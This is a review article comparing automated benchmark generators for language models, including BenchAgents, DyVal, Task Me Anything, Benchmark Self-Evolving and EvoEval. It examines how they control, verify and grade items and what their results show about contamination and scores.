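# Automated benchmark generators for language models: control, verification and seed data compared

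## What are automated benchmark generators, and how have they been compared?

An automated benchmark generator is a system that produces test items for evaluating language models. Some generators follow hand-written rules, others have a language model write the items, and many do both. Without a generator, people have to plan what the test should contain, then recruit and pay annotators to write and check the questions. This is slow and expensive, and models keep improving in the meantime.

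In *BenchAgents*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) scored six earlier generators and their own on five criteria. Reading their table requires some vocabulary, starting with what a test item is.

### Items, answers and grading rules

A benchmark is a collection of items with a method for turning responses into a score. Each item contains a prompt for the target model (the language model being evaluated) and whatever a grader needs to mark the response. For an arithmetic question, the grader needs only the correct number and the rule that the response must match it.

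Many tasks are less obliging. For a benchmark on calendar scheduling, Butt and colleagues gave their system a task description with a sample schedule for three people:

| Person | Free on Monday | Free on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 9:00–12:00, 14:00–17:00 | 10:00–15:00 |
| p2 | 15:00–18:00 | 9:00–12:00, 14:00–17:00 |
| p3 | 10:00–11:00, 13:00–16:00, 18:00–19:00 | 11:00–14:00 |

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-hour meeting that all three can attend. Only Monday 15:00–16:00 and Tuesday 11:00–12:00 are free in all three rows. Both are correct, so a grader that stored only the Monday slot would mark a Tuesday response as wrong. The grading rule therefore has to be a small program that checks any proposed slot against the schedule. If the prompt also requires the first available slot, only Monday is correct. If it asks for a ninety-minute meeting, the only correct response is that no common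 slot exists, which the calendar benchmark's answer format allows.

A generative setting is a task with many acceptable answers, so a response cannot be graded by comparing it with one stored solution. Scheduling is a mild case because code can test every condition. Butt and colleagues' other benchmark asks for a long text that includes certain topics, leaves out others and follows a given order. For that benchmark they used an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades responses or checks items.

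The choice of grading rule can change a score substantially. In the BenchAgents experiments, seven models from 2024 were scored both by the fraction of conditions a response met and by a stricter measure that gave credit only to responses that met all of them. For the same responses, most models' scores dropped by nearly 50% under the stricter measure. Grading rules can also be faulty. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that many benchmarks for AI agents have flaws in how they set up tasks or award credit. Such a flaw can affect every item a generator produces, whereas it may affect only a few items in a hand-made benchmark.

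### Why fixed benchmarks wear out

Most benchmarks are fixed sets of items, and many are public. This exposes them to contamination, which is the presence of test items or near copies in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the web, where published benchmarks appear alongside the papers, code repositories and forum posts that quote them. A model trained on an item may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem, and the score alone does not show whether this happened. Removing exact copies from the training data only partly helps, because a paraphrase or translation reveals just as much.

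A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer separates them, which can happen even without a leak. Butt and colleagues chose calendar scheduling partly because tests of OpenAI's o1-preview model had shown that the scheduling part of an earlier planning benchmark, Natural Plan, was saturated. Most items in that part involved only two participants and one day, so Butt and colleagues planned up to ten participants and seven days for their own benchmark.

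A benchmark can be saturated very soon after its release. Natural Plan came out in June 2024, and the paper with the o1-preview tests followed that October.

The content of some benchmarks also goes out of date. *MMBench-Live*, a 2026 benchmark for models that take both images and text, lists staleness, contamination and costly maintenance as weaknesses of static test sets.

*Automating benchmark design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes hand-crafted static benchmarks as quick to saturate, and dynamic ones, which change along with the models, as expensive to create and keep updated. Automated generators are meant to reduce that expense. They can write new items on demand, producing a test that no model has trained on, and those with adjustable difficulty can produce a harder test once models solve the old one.

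Fresh items only partly protect against inflated scores, though, because a developer can train a model on a million items from a public generator. If none of those items appear in the next test, there is no contamination in the strict sense, but the score will still reflect a great deal of practice on one narrow format. That practice is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can schedule meetings, but the score will be too high if scheduling stands in for planning in general.

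### What every generator has to do

Every benchmark generator has to cover four stages: choosing what to measure, producing items, checking them, and grading the responses. BenchAgents assigns each stage to a separate LLM agent (a language model plus prompts that fix its role). Systems without agents have the same stages, but people do some of the work in advance. Hand-made benchmarks have these stages too. *S-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for the safety of language models, criticises its predecessors for relying largely on human labour to write test prompts, select them and judge risky outputs.

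Choosing what to measure means picking a skill and the ways in which items may differ. For scheduling, these include the number of people, the number of days and the length of the meeting. Such a property is a controllable parameter if the user can set it and it changes the items in a known way. In a rule-based generator, the programmer makes all these choices before the program first runs. One example is DyVal, by Kaijie Zhu and colleagues, which uses a human-designed algorithm to build reasoning problems out of graphs, which are networks of points and links.

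Methods of production vary more. Task Me Anything, by Jieyu Zhang and colleagues, selects images and their scene graphs from a collection and fills in question templates. A scene graph is a structured list of the objects in an image and the relations among them. The program can therefore look up what stands to the left of the cup at the moment it writes the question. An item like that is correct by construction: the procedure that builds the question also computes the answer. (The scene graph itself may of course be wrong.)

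Ji and colleagues (2024) started from similar material in *Large Language Models as Automated Aligners for Benchmarking Vision-Language Models*. Their system, Auto-Bench, turns an image into text, such as captions, object locations and relations between objects, then prompts a model like GPT-4 to write a question, an answer and the reasoning between them. The questions are more varied than those made from templates, but the answers are no longer guaranteed to be correct because the model writes them.

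Checking is therefore especially important for generators built on language models. People can't check items as fast as models write them. Ji and colleagues, for example, ended up with 3,504,000 unfiltered sets of question, answer and reasoning and 28,500 that people had verified, a ratio of about 123 to one. Automated verification is an attempt to replace human checking with code or a model that checks whether each item is clear, solvable and correctly labelled. The errors it has to catch are often mundane. In the long-text benchmark of Butt and colleagues, the generation agent tended to write contradictory requirements for the position and sequence of content. No response could satisfy such an item, so every target model would have failed it regardless of ability.

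If code built a benchmark item, code can often grade the response too. Otherwise an LLM judge grades it, as GPT-3.5 did in Auto-Bench. Ji and colleagues report an average agreement rate of 85% in their validation of the system. Results may also be affected by self-bias, the advantage a model has on a benchmark that it generated or graded itself. This is possible in the BenchAgents experiments, where GPT-4o powered all four agents and was also among the seven target models.

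### Dynamic generation and benchmark extension

Butt and colleagues sort earlier systems into those that create benchmarks dynamically for narrow domains and those that extend benchmarks already in existence.

Dynamic generation uses a procedure to produce new test items on demand instead of storing a fixed set. The blog post *Is procedural generation really contamination resistant* describes how this works in a benchmark called PARAMETR-Bench. Its generators build each task from a random seed, a number that fully determines the result, so two laboratories can reproduce each other's test exactly by using the same seeds or create an unseen one by choosing new seeds. The author took the method from Monte Carlo simulation, which they knew from particle physics. Each task also has a configuration file with easy, medium and hard settings, which typically differ in factors such as dataset size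 and noise.

Benchmark extension makes new items by altering those in an existing benchmark. *Benchmark Self-Evolving* (Wang, Long and colleagues) uses several cooperating agents to apply six rewriting operations to existing items. Some of the new items vary the query, some test whether a model relies on shortcuts, and some isolate a smaller skill that the original problem requires. Most of the models tested did worse on the new items.

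A drop like that may mean that the models saw the original items in training, in which case the new score is more accurate. But scores would also fall if the rewriting made the problems harder or introduced errors into some of them. Telling these causes apart requires separate evidence about the difficulty and correctness of the altered items.

Extension requires a seed dataset, a set of existing test items that the generator needs to produce new ones. (The random seed in PARAMETR-Bench is unrelated.) The new test covers roughly the same ground as the old one, so scores remain comparable over time. The *MMBench-Live* pipeline gathers new images but extracts visual patterns from the original benchmark to keep successive versions alike. However, any gaps in what the original tests tend to carry over, and extension cannot produce the first benchmark for a capability that has none. Dynamic generation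 avoids both problems, but somebody has to write the procedure. Butt and colleagues consider this its main weakness, because a generator designed by hand for one kind of task does not transfer easily to another.

The two categories are less distinct than their labels suggest. Task Me Anything counts as dynamic, but it needs a collection of images and scene graphs to run. These are raw material rather than test items, so they are not a seed dataset under the definition above, though a looser definition could include them. BenchAgents classifies *AutoBencher*, a system by Li and colleagues, as a tool for improving existing benchmarks. According to the AutoBencher abstract, however, the system starts from a few desired properties, such as difficulty and the importance of the topic. A language model then proposes and refines descriptions of possible datasets until the resulting questions have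 those properties.

### The BenchAgents table

The first version of the BenchAgents paper, subtitled *Automated Benchmark Creation with Agent Interaction*, dates from 29 October 2024. Butt and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. On 7 October 2025 they posted a revision, subtitled *Multi-Agent Systems for Structured Benchmark Creation*, which extends the experiments to causal reasoning and images. The table below comes from the first version.

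Its columns carry short headings, and the discussion around the table does not define them. These working definitions follow the way the paper uses the terms:

- *Controllable parameters*: the user can fix settings, such as depth or the number of constraints, that change the items in a known way.
- *Automated verification*: code or a model checks that items are clear, solvable and correctly labelled.
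- *Supports no seed dataset*: the system can produce items without receiving existing test items. The heading is awkward, and a tick is the favourable mark.
- *Automated benchmark design*: the system itself, and not its developer, sets what the items vary in, how to check them and how to grade the answers.
- *Generative settings*: the system can handle tasks with many acceptable answers, where no single stored solution will do for grading.

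The seven rows include EvoEval, by Xia and colleagues, which uses a language model to turn existing coding benchmarks into new problems. The row "Yuan et al." keeps its published label because it is not clear which system it describes.

| System | Controllable parameters | Automated verification | Supports no seed dataset | Automated benchmark design | Generative settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
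| EvoEval | ✓* | ✓* | × | × | ✓* |
| Task Me Anything | ✓ | – | × | × | × |
| Benchmark Self-Evolving | ✓ | ✓ | × | × | × |
| "Yuan et al." | ✓ | ✓ | × | × | × |
| AutoBencher | ✓ | ✓ | × | × | × |
| DyVal | ✓ | – | ✓ | × | × |
| BenchAgents | ✓* | ✓* | ✓* | ✓ | ✓* |

The seven marks with an asterisk are less certain than the others. They appear as tildes in text extracted from the paper's PDF, and a tilde might mean "partly", but a tick is more likely. Four of the seven are in the row for BenchAgents itself and concern features that the paper claims without reservation. For instance, it calls the seed prompts optional. There is a little more doubt about EvoEval, because the paper mentions manual examination alongside that system's automatic checks.

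The dashes are also unclear because the caption has no key. Both belong to systems that compute answers by rule, DyVal and Task Me Anything. A dash may mean that there is nothing to verify because items are correct by construction, or that the system has no verification step. How the two systems rank depends heavily on which reading is right.

### How far to trust it

The people who drew up the table also built BenchAgents, one of the systems it compares. BenchAgents is the only system with a favourable mark in every column, and the only one with a tick for automated benchmark design. This is acceptable, since papers on new systems routinely explain what those systems add. *Embodied-BenchClaw* (2026) introduces a generator for tests of spatial intelligence in embodied AI, and its own comparison table lists BenchAgents among the earlier systems. The accompanying text describes BenchAgents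 as closely related work that focuses mainly on general generative tasks such as planning and constrained writing.

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which columns are chosen. BenchAgents would have done worse with a column for low running cost, since the paper lists as a limitation that using several agents costs more than using code alone or single calls to a model. A column for independence from people would also have counted against it. In its experiments, developers reviewed and edited the plans, code and prompts before the agents used them, and supplied some of the scheduling conditions, such as the requirement that a meeting take the first available slot. The table also has no column for the share of faulty items, which is probably the figure a prospective user would want first. A tick records only that a feature exists, so a verification step that catches nearly every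 bad item would get the same mark as one that misses half of them.

The row "Yuan et al." has a more basic defect. In their discussion of related work, Butt and colleagues credit Yuan and colleagues with "AutoBench", a system that annotates images with question-answer pairs to evaluate vision-language models skill by skill. But the paper listed under Yuan's name in their references is *S-Eval*, which is about safety and doesn't involve annotating images. The description closely fits Auto-Bench by Ji and colleagues, which covers four main abilities and sixteen narrower ones, so Butt and colleagues almost certainly meant to cite that paper.

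It is harder to tell which of the two systems received the marks. The same paper's introduction cites Yuan and colleagues again, among methods that generate test data from prompt templates, and does not mention images. The answer matters most for the last column, where the row has a cross under generative settings, although *S-Eval* presents itself as an open-ended evaluation. Anyone who quotes the row as a verdict on S-Eval may be quoting another system's marks.

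Some of the names are also easy to confuse. Auto-Bench, which the BenchAgents paper spells without the hyphen, and *AutoBencher* are separate systems by separate teams. Auto-Bench writes questions about images, while *AutoBencher* searches for datasets with chosen properties, including sets of unsafe prompts that existing models fail to decline. A third system, *AutoBench-V*, which is not in the table, is also for vision-language models. It uses text-to-image models to create the pictures and a vision-language model to manage the questions and grading.

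## How can test items be generated from rules alone?

Two of the systems in the BenchAgents table, DyVal and Task Me Anything, generate their items without a language model. Ordinary code chooses each item's components, calculates the answer and fills in the wording, so generation takes little compute and the answers are dependable.

### From a tree to a question

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) splits a generator into three parts: a generation algorithm that builds a random structure, constraints that limit what it may build, and a description function that turns the result into text. In the tested version, the structure is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way links, where following the links never leads back to the same node.

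For arithmetic and logic, the graph is a tree. The program starts at the top node (the root), picks an operation such as addition, and creates the nodes that will supply its inputs. It does the same for each new node until the tree reaches the chosen depth. The bottom nodes, called leaves, get random values, which are whole numbers from 1 to 10 in arithmetic and true or false in logic. For questions about routes through a network, the program instead creates unconnected nodes and links each to a random number of others.

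Some of DyVal's constraints keep items valid, for example by ruling out division by zero. The others are its controllable parameters, which for trees are the depth, the width (the number of children per node), and the numbers of extra links and irrelevant sentences. Raising these generally lowered scores, although no setting corresponds to a fixed level of difficulty.

The description function writes one stock sentence per node and adds a question about the root. It can put the ingredients before the results, reverse that order or shuffle the sentences.

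One of the published arithmetic items has six nodes, with names that carry no meaning:

| Node | How it gets its value | Value | Does the prompt give the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | random leaf | 9 | yes |
| aab | random leaf | 3 | yes |
| aad | random leaf | 4 | yes |
| aac | aaa + aab | 12 | no |
| aae | square root of aad | 2 | no |
| aaf (root) | aac − aae | 10 | no, this is the answer |

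The prompt contains the three leaf values, the three rules and a question about the value of aaf. The program calculates aaf from 12 and 2, so it has the answer, 10, before it writes the problem. The item is therefore correct by construction, and nobody has to solve the finished problem to get its answer. A much larger tree only requires more arithmetic from the program.

For questions about whether one node in a network can be reached from another, the program must build the graph and then run a standard search, which still gives an exact answer.

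Neither paper describes a separate check on every item, which probably explains the dashes in the BenchAgents table.

### When the rules are wrong

An item is correct by construction only if the code solves the problem that the text describes. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, audited two public collections of rule-based generators, using language models to flag suspicious cases and people to confirm them. They found serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine generators in SynLogic.

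One of the SynLogic generators makes futoshiki puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid with numbers that must obey the "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells. The program first creates a valid grid of numbers and stores it as the solution. It then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side, so every sign has an even chance of contradicting the stored solution. With the default four signs, only one stored solution in 16 should fit its puzzle.

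Other faults are subtler. A Reasoning Gym task about powers prints negative numbers without brackets, so the prompt shows −2², which by convention equals −4, while the stored answer is 4. Another task is to count the rectangles in a drawing, but the stored answer is the number that the program drew, which leaves out any new ones formed where they overlap. The grader for a third task gives full marks to any answer that isn't blank.

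In the first three cases, a model can lose marks for answering the displayed question correctly. Sileo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is not a fair ranking of the collections, since they had already used the same method to correct their own generators repeatedly.

Some later generators add a check after construction. *ArgGYM* (2026), which tests reasoning with arguments that other arguments can defeat, runs each candidate through a symbolic engine and discards those that fail. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use solvers to confirm that a problem has exactly one solution or to list all of them, and they criticise DyVal for offering no such guarantee. The guarantee matters a great deal for a Sudoku, where the clues may fit several grids, but hardly at all for an arithmetic tree, which can only have one value. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) generates the image,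 question and answer for each visual puzzle from one sampled state, and checks for alternative solutions wherever the task requires a unique one.

### How often do items repeat?

To show that newly generated items would really be new, Zhu and colleagues calculated the chance that two independently generated trees are identical. Suppose a tree has depth d and width w, with k possible operations and n possible leaf values. It has w^(d−1) leaves and (w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1) nodes that hold operations. Two trees match only if every one of those choices matches, so the probability is

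P = 1 / (k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1))).

The arithmetic task has six operations and ten leaf values, which gives these results for the four levels in the DyVal experiments:

| Level | Depth, width | Operation nodes | Leaves | Chance that two items match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 600 |
| D2 | 3, 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 in 2.16 million |
| D3 | 3, 3 | 4 | 9 | about 1 in 1.3 trillion |
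| D4 | 4, 2 | 7 | 8 | about 1 in 28 trillion |

The last figure is about 3.6 × 10^-14. The paper gives around 10^-15, which is too low by a factor of 36, but both numbers are tiny. The formula covers the base case, and extra links or added descriptions would make matches even rarer.

At the easiest level, however, a set of 500 items drawn from 600 equally likely trees would contain only about 340 different ones, and more than half the items in a newly drawn second set would also appear in the first.

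A whole test is also more likely to contain a repeat than a single pair is to match, since 500 items form 124,750 pairs. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) uses the birthday problem formula, which gives the chance of at least one repeat among M items drawn from N possibilities as roughly 1 − exp(−(M² − M)/2N). For 500 items at level D2, this is nearly 6%.

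Even these figures are optimistic, because the theorem assumes that every operation takes w values. Squares and square roots take only one, as in the item above, so trees with many of them are smaller and have fewer places to differ. If the program picks all six operations equally often, two items match about once in 150 pairs at D1 and once in 48,000 at D4. A set of 500 items at D4, the hardest level, would then contain two or three matching pairs, which is harmless but far more than a rate of one in 28 trillion would produce.

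The guarantee for network questions is weaker. The main text presents 1/(n − 1)! as an upper bound on the chance that two graphs with n nodes match, but the appendix calls it a lower bound, which cannot show that matches are rare.

Srivastava and colleagues report more than 10^15 possibilities for each of their 44 tasks. In their formal argument, they count combinations of parameter settings and random seeds, but two seeds can produce the same problem. For example, DyVal's easiest arithmetic level has at most 600 trees, no matter how many seeds the user tries.

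### What DyVal found in 2023

The DyVal experiments covered seven tasks. Two were arithmetic and linear equations. Three were logic tasks: evaluating true-or-false expressions, deducing conclusions from premises, and working back from a conclusion to its premises. The other two used networks. In one, a model had to decide whether one node could be reached from another, and in the other it had to find the route with the highest total value. Each task had four levels with 500 items per dataset, and Zhu and colleagues ran each dataset three times with different seeds.

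GPT-4 did best among the eight models. Its average arithmetic score fell from 99% at the easiest level to 79% at the hardest, while GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 97% to about 72%. Eighty-two people with at least a bachelor's degree each attempted five of the hardest problems from each mathematics and logic dataset. Both GPT models beat the human average on most tasks.

WizardMath-13B, Xwin-13B and phi-1.5 had done very well on fixed benchmarks, but all three scored zero on every DyVal task ("almost 0" in the appendix). Zhu and colleagues suggest contamination or poor training data as possible reasons.

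However, some of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of zero suggests that the models mostly failed to give an answer the grader could recognise. The prompts required the final answer between sets of angle brackets, and a small model trained to do well on particular benchmarks may not have managed that. Failing to follow the format is a weakness, but it is not evidence that the models had memorised the older tests.

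Guessing distorted other results. Llama 2 13B's score on the reachability task rose from about 24% to 38% as the graphs grew larger, but it was answering "true" more often and leaving fewer questions unanswered, and it almost never answered "false". When the researchers generated equal numbers of true and false items, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "true" every time and scored 50%. A rule-based generator can easily balance true and false items, since each item's answer is known and the program can discard the surplus.

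The order of the description also affected scores. On the largest reachability graphs, GPT-4 scored 63% when the description put each node after the nodes it led to, and 77% when the order was reversed. These figures come from the results table, which contradicts the accompanying text on the direction of the effect. The underlying problems were of the same kind, so a DyVal score depends partly on how the description function orders its sentences.

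The researchers also tested the effect of training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 100 generated items per task, taken from the three easier levels. Its accuracy rose from 50.00% to 96.53% on the hardest reachability items and from 55.27% to 85.10% on the backward-reasoning logic task.

Researchers disagree about how to treat such gains. Srivastava and colleagues consider learning a general strategy from similar problems to be genuine learning that their benchmark should measure. In *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that training on the output of public generators can cause another form of contamination, because the training items come from the same distribution as the test.

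DyVal offers some support for the first view, because Llama 2 13B also improved on six existing benchmarks after training on generated items. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had been answering "true" to everything before it saw a hundred examples, which may only have taught it what the task required.

The issue has since become more pressing. According to *Frontier Learning* (2026), developers increasingly include procedurally generated problems in the later stages of training, especially to improve general reasoning.

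### Task Me Anything

Pictures pose an extra problem because the program needs a description of what they show. *Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real images and videos that already have scene graphs, whereas DyVal needs no such data. It also generates scenes from 1,996 three-dimensional objects, which people had labelled with properties such as colour and material.

The simplest scenes are grids of four or nine object pictures. For more realistic ones, the program places objects on a virtual table and renders the view with Blender, a 3D graphics tool. It makes videos by moving or rotating the objects.

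The system has 28 task generators, each a Python program for one type of question, such as how many objects of a certain kind are in an image. The program first writes a task plan, a short record of what the scene must contain. A plan might call for two apples, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. The program then draws the scene, fills in the question template, takes the answer "2" from the plan and adds plausible wrong options. The background and the other objects can vary, so one plan can produce many items.

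Zhang and colleagues put the total at over 750 million possible questions, and their counts for the individual generators add up to about 793 million. Most of these come from pairing objects. There are 61.6 million questions about where one object lies relative to another in a grid, but only 494 about how many objects have a given colour. Real images and videos supply about 1.26 million questions, or 0.16% of the total. The total is so large because a few question forms can be filled in many ways, mostly with artificial scenes.

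The artificial scenes seem to be informative about how models compare on real images. Across 18 models, rankings on real images had a correlation of 0.85 with rankings on the grids and 0.79 with rankings on the tabletop images. Two people also answered a random sample of questions and scored between 92% and 100% depending on the generator, with the lowest score for identifying rotating objects in video. Some of the errors may be the annotators' own, but a question can also be hard to answer from the picture even when its stored answer is correct.

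No one can run a model on 750 million questions, so the system works mainly with task plans, which are small records that the program can list without drawing anything. Someone who wants to compare models on the shapes of rotating objects can select the relevant plans and generate only the items they describe.

Other requests are harder to narrow down. Finding the ten tasks on which a model does worst would, strictly speaking, require testing all of them. The system offers three ways to approximate the result within a fixed budget:

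- *Random* tests the model on a random sample and ignores everything else.
- *Fitting* also starts with a random sample, but uses the results to train a small statistical model that predicts accuracy on the remaining plans.
- *Active* works in rounds, using the latest predictions to choose which plans to test next.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,137 queries, taking the correct results from a database of over 24 million model responses. The first row below gives the hit rate, and the others give F1, a score that penalises both wrong results and missing ones.

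| Query | Random | Fitting | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best or worst tasks | 42.3% | 46.8% | 70.6% |
| Tasks above or below a threshold | 44.1% | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| Tasks where one model beats another | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.9% |
| Tasks where a model departs from its own average | 35.0% | 43.9% | 56.4% |

The active method helps most with finding extremes and barely helps with thresholds. Even at its best, it misses a fair number of the correct results, so a developer can use it to find some weaknesses but not all of them.

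### The part that people have to write

Both systems can generate unlimited items, but only of the kinds their programmers anticipated. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that every new task needs its own generation algorithm, and that tasks without a clear structure may be hard to fit into DyVal. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding a task generator takes coding skills, which excludes researchers who have good ideas for tests but cannot program.

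A language model could take over some of this work. DyVal tried this for the wording, giving GPT-4 the six-node item above and asking for a realistic application problem with the same numbers. GPT-4 wrote about a warehouse with room for 9 crates and an extra area for 3 more. It turned the square root of 4 into four special crates that take up the space of two when stacked.

This is livelier than "aaf", but it changes the problem. The text now states the 2 that the target model was supposed to calculate. It is also unclear why storing crates should reduce a warehouse's total capacity, as the stored answer of 10 requires. Zhu and colleagues found such rewrites hard to verify and left them for future work. Zhang and colleagues likewise avoided image-generation models because these could introduce errors.

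In *A2RBench* (2026), a language model writes abstract reasoning tasks, and code then verifies them. This removes much of the manual work, but the tasks can only be as complex as the model can devise.

DyVal's one test outside formal reasoning was sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). Random trees would not have produced natural sentences, so the researchers took sentences from an existing dataset, SST-2, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo extract their grammatical structure and suggest replacements for nouns and adjectives. They discarded changes that altered the meaning. Llama 2 7B scored 90.37% on the original sentences and 72.03% on the new ones. This test was not generated from rules alone, since it needed both a language model and existing test items.

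## How can an existing benchmark be turned into new test items?

Extending an existing benchmark avoids some of the work of writing a generator, because people have already written and answered the seed items. Two systems in the BenchAgents table take this approach: Benchmark Self-Evolving for reasoning questions and EvoEval for programming problems.

### Six ways to rewrite a problem

Wang and colleagues divide an item into a context, a question and an answer, and use six operations to rewrite the context or the question. They illustrate these operations with a problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day.

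| Direction | Operation | Change to Janet's problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable | Question alternating | How much does she earn in a week if she also puts two eggs a day in an omelette? | $98 |
| Scalable | Question complicating | How many days does she need to save $100? | 6 |
| Robust | Context paraphrasing | The same facts in different words | $18 |
| Robust | Context noising | She also has cows, but doesn't sell their milk | $18 |
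| Robust | Polarity reversing | 20 eggs, five eaten, $2.50 each | $27.50 |
| Fine-grained | Sub-ability question | Which steps does the calculation need? | Count the eggs for sale, then work out the income |

Items in the scalable direction use new or harder questions about the same context, while items in the robust direction keep the question and alter the context. Each fine-grained item tests one part of the solution: planning the steps, recognising unstated facts or finding the relevant information.

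"Polarity reversing" is a slightly misleading name, since in this example it only changes the numbers. The new answer is (20 − 5 − 4) × 2.50 = $27.50. If the system had kept the old answer of $18, it would have marked every correct response as wrong. DyVal would calculate the answer in code, but here GPT-4 does it and can get it wrong.

Four agents, all running on GPT-4, divide the work:

1. The pre-filter solves each seed item and keeps it only if its answer matches the reference.
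2. The creator applies an operation and writes the new answer.
3. The option formulator adds a wrong answer.
4. The verifier judges the two answers separately. An item survives only if the verifier accepts the first and rejects the second.

The wrong answer is included to catch a verifier that accepts answers too readily. This double verification removed about 24% of the new items. On GSM8K, it rejected 6% of the paraphrases but 43% of the complicated questions, where GPT-4 had to work out a longer solution.

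Wang and colleagues checked 115 items that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and judged 110 to be accurate. A faulty answer key makes a correct response look wrong, so faulty items should be more common in this sample than in the full set. Faults therefore seem to explain only a small part of the accuracy ChatGPT lost.

### What happened to the scores

The researchers took 100 items from each of four datasets: GSM8K, CLUTRR (deducing family relationships), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The table gives each model's percentage score on the original items, followed by its score on the scalable and robust versions.

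| Model | GSM8K | CLUTRR | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 87 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 98 |
| ChatGPT | 92 → 73 | 82 → 73 | 91 → 65 | 91 → 92 |
| ChatGLM | 67 → 56 | 74 → 62 | 74 → 67 | 88 → 89 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59 → 54 | 35 → 41 | 75 → 79 | 92 → 89 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 → 33 | 55 → 48 | 74 → 77 | 80 → 81 |

GPT-4's original scores are perfect because the pre-filter removed every item that GPT-4 got wrong. The StrategyQA column covers only 57 new items, so the gains for Llama and Mistral amount to two items each.

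Complicated questions lowered scores the most, followed by reversed contexts and alternative questions. Paraphrasing and irrelevant facts had little effect.

Wang and colleagues report that the new items widen the gaps between models. On GSM8K, GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT grew from 8 points to 20. But GPT-4 had selected the seeds, written the new items and rejected those it disagreed with, so self-bias may account for some of that lead. Among the other four models, the gap between best and worst shrank on all four datasets, falling from 52 points to 40 on GSM8K.

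### EvoEval

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, extended HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. GPT-4 rewrote the problems in five ways that change the task, producing 100 new problems each time. One of the seeds asks for the number of vowels in a string:

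| Version | What the new problem asks for | Average drop across models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | The same count, with an additional custom list of vowels | 58.7% |
| Creative | An alias, created by rules about vowels and consonants | 50.2% |
| Subtle | A count of lowercase vowels only | 5.0% |
| Combine | The vowels in planets' names, sorted by orbit | 78.1% |
| Tool Use | The frequency of each vowel, with a helper function that recognises vowels | 4.9% |

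Two further versions, Verbose and Concise, reword all 164 problems without changing the task. This brings the total to 828.

A new programming problem needs a reference solution and tests. GPT-4 writes a solution and test inputs, and the system runs the solution on them to get the expected outputs. GPT-4 then corrects the examples in the description and writes a second solution to the revised problem. If the two solutions give different outputs, GPT-4 rewrites the description and the process repeats. Once the outputs match, the system keeps the problem, the solution and the tests.

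Agreement is evidence that the description is clear, but GPT-4 could misread a problem the same way twice. Xia and colleagues therefore checked every problem and solution themselves and fixed the remaining faults. They then used a language model to generate more tests.

Across 51 models, scores dropped by an average of 39.4% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 80% to about 48%. This is the plain average of the five figures above, so it depends heavily on which versions are included. With only Subtle and Tool Use, the drop would have been about 5%.

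Xia and colleagues report that individual models' scores drop by 19.6% to 47.7%. Both figures match the results table only if each model's average includes its original HumanEval score, which makes the drop look smaller. On the five new sets alone, the drop ranges from about 23.5% to 57.2%.

Model rankings changed considerably between HumanEval and EvoEval. The top five models were within 10% of each other on HumanEval, but more than 20% apart on average on EvoEval. OpenChat, a small open model, ranked 12th on HumanEval and 38th on EvoEval's Tool Use problems. WizardCoder-1.1 and Phind-CodeLlama-2 had similar HumanEval scores, at 73.8% and 70.7%, but solved 48% and 22% of the Difficult problems. Some of the other changes are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4 overtaking GPT-4-Turbo on Difficult by two problems out of 100.

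### Does a drop mean that the model had memorised the answers?

Scores also fall when the new items are harder or faulty. The Difficult problems were meant to be harder, so low scores on them are weak evidence of contamination.

EvoEval's Subtle problems allow a better comparison because they are about as hard as their seeds. Scores on them were 24.0% lower than on the 100 original problems they were made from. (The 5.0% figure compares them with all 164 originals, including harder ones.) In one Subtle problem, a bank account starts with a balance of one instead of zero, and GPT-4 wrote code that started at zero. This looks like recall of the original, although it could also be careless reading.

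Rewording alone had a smaller effect. Models trained to follow instructions lost 3.4% on Verbose and 4.0% on Concise, while base models, which lack that training, improved slightly.

Xia and colleagues also split 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller problems each. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the originals, but it solved both parts of only 37 of those. The parts should be easier than the whole, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. Memorisation of the originals could explain it, as could an unclear description of one of the parts.

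Another approach is to write new items that match the old ones in difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, matched to the originals in number of steps and size of answers. People could barely tell the two sets apart, and solved slightly more of the new problems in 15 minutes. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

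On this set, GSM1k, the largest drop was 8%, and GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no sign of overfitting. Added difficulty therefore probably explains more of ChatGPT's 19-point drop on the rewritten GSM8K items than memorisation does.

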